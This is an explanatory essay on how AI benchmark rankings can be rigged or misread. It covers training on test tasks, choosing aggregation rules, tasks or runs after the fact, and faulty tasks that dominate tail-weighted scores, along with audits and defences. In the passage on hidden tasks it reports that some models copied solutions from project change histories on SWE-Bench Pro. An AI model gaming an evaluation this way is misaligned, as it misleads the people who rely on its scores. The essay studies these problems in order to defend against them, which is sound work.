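In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. Training a model on a task's test data is then like bribing a voter to move one candidate up their ranking while keeping the others in the same order, which election researchers call shift bribery. The price of the bribe is the same however far the candidate moves, so the briber loses nothing by moving the candidate to the top of that voter's ranking.

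The match is exact for rules that use only between-system ranks, if moving up on one task never lowers a model's overall place. Finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort under the Borda count or mean win rate is therefore NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection in practice because benchmarks have few tasks. Gordienko and colleagues solved thousands of cases exactly on a laptop in about two hours.

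The minimum number of tasks depends on the summary rule:

- **Mean.** The developer trains on the tasks with the most room for improvement until the gains cover the model's total shortfall behind the leader.
- **Median.** About half of the model's scores have to reach the highest median among its rivals.
- **Pairwise majority.** The model has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.
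- **Mean win rate.** The model has to catch up with every rival's win rate using the same set of tasks.

They treated each model in turn as the one whose developer cheats. The table gives the median number of tasks needed on MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models). The top quarter is the quarter of models with the highest mean scores.

| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
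|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

The mean is easier to manipulate than the win rate because a few very large gains can offset low scores elsewhere. Under almost every rule, models near the top need to improve on fewer tasks to reach first place, and their developers have the most to gain from reaching it. The win rate has the drawback that a model's score depends on which other models are included. The HELM team used mean scores for a 2025 leaderboard partly for that reason.

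Gordienko and colleagues describe their assumptions as favourable to the cheating developer, because a trained task gets a perfect score and scores on the other tasks don't fall. But they also assume that training on one task never helps with another. On a benchmark with many similar tasks, a developer might need to train on fewer tasks than the table shows.

#### What the count would depend on under tail weights

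The study didn't test any tail-weighted rule, but its assumptions let us work out how the count would behave. Training changes only one model, so the leader's score $L$ is a fixed target. A trained task rises to 100 and moves to the top of the model's own order, where it has the least weight. The developer therefore does best to train on the worst tasks first, since that leaves the highest scores in the heavily weighted places. After training on the $k$ worst of $n$ tasks, the model has its old scores from position $k+1$ upwards, followed by $k$ perfect scores. The count is the smallest $k$ for which

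$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-k} w_i\,x_{(i+k)} \;+\; 100\sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} w_i \;\ge\; L.$$

Whether a developer can overtake the leader by cheating on its model's worst task depends on how well the model does on its next-worst tasks, and on whether the leader has weak tasks too. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. The leader scores 90 on nine and 40 on one, and the cheating developer's model scores 60 on nine and 20 on one.

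| Rule | Leader's score | Tasks the developer has to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 40 | 1 |
| Mean | 85 | 7 |
| Linear weights | 80.9 | 8 |
| Mean of the worst two | 65 | 9 |

The minimum is by far the easiest to game, because fixing one task is enough to lift the model's score above the leader's one weak result. The mean of the worst two is the hardest, because it stays at 60 until only one untrained task is left. So steeper weights don't reliably give more protection against gaming. If the leader scored the same on every task, gaming any tail-weighted score would require training on at least as many tasks as gaming the mean, since tail weights can lower the other model's score but not the leader's. If the leader's scores are uneven, the number of tasks can be higher or lower than for the mean, and nobody seems to have calculated it for a real benchmark.

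#### Hidden tasks

The obvious defence is to keep the tasks secret. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple questions, released only about 20% of its prompts. Secrecy makes it harder to train on the exact questions, but developers can still train on tasks of the same kind. Secrecy also fails if the answers are available elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the software projects' change histories.

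A developer who can submit many versions can also learn from the scores alone. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, across 2,047 datasets, choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score gave an AUC 0.040 higher on average than choosing one at random. The effect was about as strong on large datasets as on small ones. Part of that gain may be real, because the best of ten configurations is often better than a random one. A limit on submissions would reduce the problem, but outsiders still couldn't check hidden tasks for faults.

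### Changing which tasks and groups count

Adding copies of an easy task reduces the share of the weight that falls on the worst results. Suppose a benchmark gains two near-copies of the first task, on which A scores 95 and B scores 80. With seven tasks, linear weights give A 75.9 and B 75.7, so A overtakes B although neither system has changed.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes that similar tasks share their weight. The designer places the tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and draws a ball of the same radius around each. The total weight is spread evenly over the region the balls cover. Where balls overlap, the weight is split equally among their tasks. Each task's weight is the sum of what it receives across its ball.

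For example, suppose three tasks lie on a line and the radius is 1. If the first two are a distance of 1 apart and the third is far away, the first two get 30% of the weight each and the third gets 40%. If the first two were identical, they would get 25% each, and if all three were far apart, each would get a third. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that every task keeps some weight, that near-copies get nearly equal weights, and that adding a near-copy barely changes the weights of distant tasks.

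These are task weights, but an evaluator can combine them with rank weights in the same way as population shares. Exact copies of a task then together take up the same interval of the scale as the original did. With $\varphi(p) = 2(1-p)$, A scores 68.3 and B scores 74.4 regardless of the number of copies of the first task.

The method needs someone to supply the distances between tasks, and whoever does so decides which tasks count as copies. The work is also theoretical, so we don't know how much these weights would change an actual leaderboard.

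Redrawing groups has similar effects. If a model answers 50% of 100 questions correctly in one language and 90% of 300 questions in a related one, reporting the two as one language family raises the minimum from 50% to 80%. Splitting a strong group can also raise the score, as when dividing one into three raised a linear score from 63.3 to 74 in the earlier example. A developer could merge the weak groups and split the strong ones. Fixing the groups in advance prevents this, but a group that looks fine may still contain a subgroup on which the system does badly.

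The crudest way to game the score is to leave out the worst task. Without the fifth task, A's linear score rises from 70.1 to 90.1 and its mean from 79 to 91.25.

With ordinary scores, the choice of tasks can change which method wins. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing just four datasets, the number they say most studies report, they could make 46% of the methods look best and put 77% in the top three. Dehghani and colleagues found six different winners among the 70 ways to choose four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks.

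*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selective reporting can make a bad method look good. Its example is a deliberately bad method that discards the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. The method beat the standard one on all twenty datasets selected for the comparison, but not on the full archive. The paper notes that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether a researcher picked a subset before or after seeing the results. A fixed list of tasks prevents developers from picking a subset, but the benchmark's makers still choose which tasks to include.

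### Discarding runs and choosing the rule afterwards

Suppose a system scores 90 in nine runs and 0 in the tenth. Its mean is 81 and the mean of its worst fifth is 45. If the developer discards the failed run, both become 90.

Evaluators may have an innocent reason to discard a run, such as a crash. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) warns that deleting only the affected method's results can make a method that fails on the hardest data look better than it is. Deleting the same repetition for every method makes the comparison fairer, but it discards valid results and, in a robustness test, may remove the cases that matter most. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) discusses replacing a missing result with that of a simpler method, as a practitioner might do. The score then measures the two methods combined, so it doesn't show how well the original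 method works on its own.

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, describe another rule, from a study that compared methods for predicting patients' survival. If a method failed in less than 20% of the repetitions on a dataset, the researchers replaced the missing scores with the average of its other results. If it failed more often, they used the score of a random prediction. In the ten runs above, this rule would turn the 0 into a 90. That erases the rare failures that tail weights are meant to catch, though it may be acceptable for estimating an average. Counting every failed run as a zero is harder to exploit, despite the problem with outages.

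A developer can also choose the weights or the cut-off after seeing the results. A's developers could report the mean and claim a lead of 3 points, while B's could report the mean of the worst two and claim a lead of 14.

Nießl and colleagues used the survival study to measure how much such choices can change a ranking. They combined nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways of handling failed repetitions and four summary rules, which produced 288 rankings of 13 methods. Eight methods came first in at least one ranking, and another four ranked second at best. When choices were changed one at a time to improve a method's rank, 11 of the 13 methods needed no more than two changes to the original choices.

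The choice of datasets and performance measure usually mattered more than the summary rule, although the largest single change came from replacing the mean with the median. None of the four summary rules gave extra weight to bad results, so the study doesn't show how much freedom choosing tail weights would add.

Evaluators can remove most of this freedom by publishing the weights, the cut-off and the treatment of failed runs before they test any system. The plan needs a public date, because readers of a finished study can't otherwise check when these choices were made. Published weights can still be poorly chosen, and they let developers calculate which task is most worth training on.

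A full table of outcomes lets readers recalculate the score with other weights and see whether the order of the systems changes. But the table can't show whether someone discarded runs beforehand, and it shows every developer where their system is weakest.

### How a faulty task can get the heaviest weight

The upper reference for normalisation can change which task counts as the worst, as the lower reference did in the earlier example of tests with two and four options. Suppose a system scores 60 on task X and 45 on task Y. If the upper reference is 100 for both, Y is the worst task. If the upper reference is the best known score, which is 90 on X and 50 on Y, the normalised scores are 67 and 90, and X is the worst.

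The choice matters most when no system can do a task. Suppose we add a sixth task to the running example. Guessing earns 10 points on it, and a faulty answer key keeps every system near that score. A scores 12, the best result so far, and B scores 8.

| Upper reference for the sixth task | A's score on it | B's score on it | A, linear weights | B, linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score (100) | 2.2 | −2.2 | 50.7 | 52.7 |
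| Best known score (12) | 100 | −100 | 73.6 | 24.8 |

With the second reference, a four-point difference that may be pure luck puts A far ahead. Clipping B's score at 0 would raise its total to 53.3, but B would still trail A.

#### Why faults collect in the tail

Faulty tasks are more common among the lowest results than elsewhere. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks in which an AI agent reads a report of a software problem and writes a fix. Hidden tests decide whether the fix is correct. Two AI systems looked for tests that could reject a correct fix. A suspicion counted only if the tests actually rejected an alternative fix that followed the report.

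The researchers then compared these faults with how often a small model solved each task in eight attempts. The model never solved 77 of the 512 sampled tasks, and 57 of those (74%) had a faulty test, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. These 77 tasks make up the worst 15% of the sample, so a mean of the worst 15% would reflect test quality more than the model's ability. On one task, adding one sentence to the description raised the model's result from zero successes to seven out of eight.

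AI systems made most of these judgements, but labels from human annotators in another study showed a similar contrast, 61% to 21%.

Other audits have found faults in widely used benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's coding tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, even though people had screened the benchmark for this kind of fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

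Faulty tasks may be more common in the areas where people care most about bad results. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, but 42.2% in safety and alignment and 41.5% in medicine.

Under linear weights, adding a faulty task on which every system scores 0 shrinks all totals by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. A fault that affects only some systems is worse, as the logging error in B's results showed.

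*What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) describes a case of this in a benchmark for methods that trace failures in cloud software to their cause. Fifty data files contained the same column twice. On those cases, a method called CIRCA was 22% accurate with the extra column and 82% accurate without it. With the faulty files, a rival called CausalRCA beat CIRCA by 18 points on one part of the benchmark. With the files corrected, CausalRCA was about 6 points behind, a gap that could be chance. A change in other software had also made CausalRCA return the columns in the order of the input file, and neither this fault nor the duplicate column produced an error message.

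#### What audits can and can't fix

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit's results, the unstated requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. With a tail-weighted score, auditing the lowest-scoring tasks first makes sense because they carry the most weight.

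A statistical model can help auditors decide which test items to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses one to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others.

A simpler method is to look for questions on which many models choose the same answer and the answer key lists a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. All 12 chose the same answer, against the key, on 69 questions. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. But the method would have missed 51 of 85 errors that an earlier review had corrected.

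Auditors also disagree about how many tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked the whole benchmark and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, fewer than OpenAI's estimate of 30% broken tasks. Removing every task that no system solves would avoid such judgements, but it would also remove valid hard tasks. In the SWE-Gym sample, auditors found no uncorrectable fault of this kind in about a quarter of the never-solved tasks.

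An audit that covers only the lowest-scoring tasks is also biased. It can find correct answers that the scorer rejected, but it misses wrong answers that the scorer accepted, because those are among the good results. Zhang and colleagues found that at least 26% of the distinct passing fixes they examined were wrong, and that such errors were common at every level of difficulty. Correcting only the low results therefore makes systems look better than they are. If developers check only their own system's worst tasks, only that system's score benefits. Auditors should check the same tasks for every system, along with a random sample of apparent successes.

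### Misreading an honest score

Readers can misread a score even if nobody has manipulated it and every task works. For example, they may mistake the worst observed result for the worst possible one, although the minimum tends to fall as more results come in. Reporting A's 30 as "the worst of five" would help, but readers still wouldn't know how much lower a sixth result could be.

Readers can also take a low score as a sign that a system is fragile when the task is simply hard. Kelly and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped 544 prompts into families of four. The five best models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but on average they got all four attempts right in 85.8% of families.

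Most of this drop comes from requiring all four attempts to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, all four would succeed about 88.5% of the time. The individual errors are more informative, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which suggests a specific weakness. On benchmarks with harder tasks, regret can help distinguish a weak system from a hard task.

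The opposite mistake is to treat a uniformly mediocre system as robust. A system that scored 60 on all five tasks would beat A on the mean of the worst two results, 60 to 59, despite scoring 28 to 35 points lower than A on four of the five tasks. Linear weights would still favour A, by 70.1 to 60.

A related problem appeared in the survival study that Nießl and colleagues reanalysed. Kaplan–Meier, the study's simplest baseline, ignores all information about individual patients, yet it ranked as high as third under some combinations of choices. Those rankings didn't use tail weights, but they show why a benchmark should include a trivial baseline. If a system's tail score is no better than the baseline's, its consistent results aren't evidence of skill.

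Reporting the ordinary mean next to the tail score also reveals a uniformly mediocre system, since a mean of 60 is well below A's 79. Which system to use still depends on how much harm a result of 30 would do.
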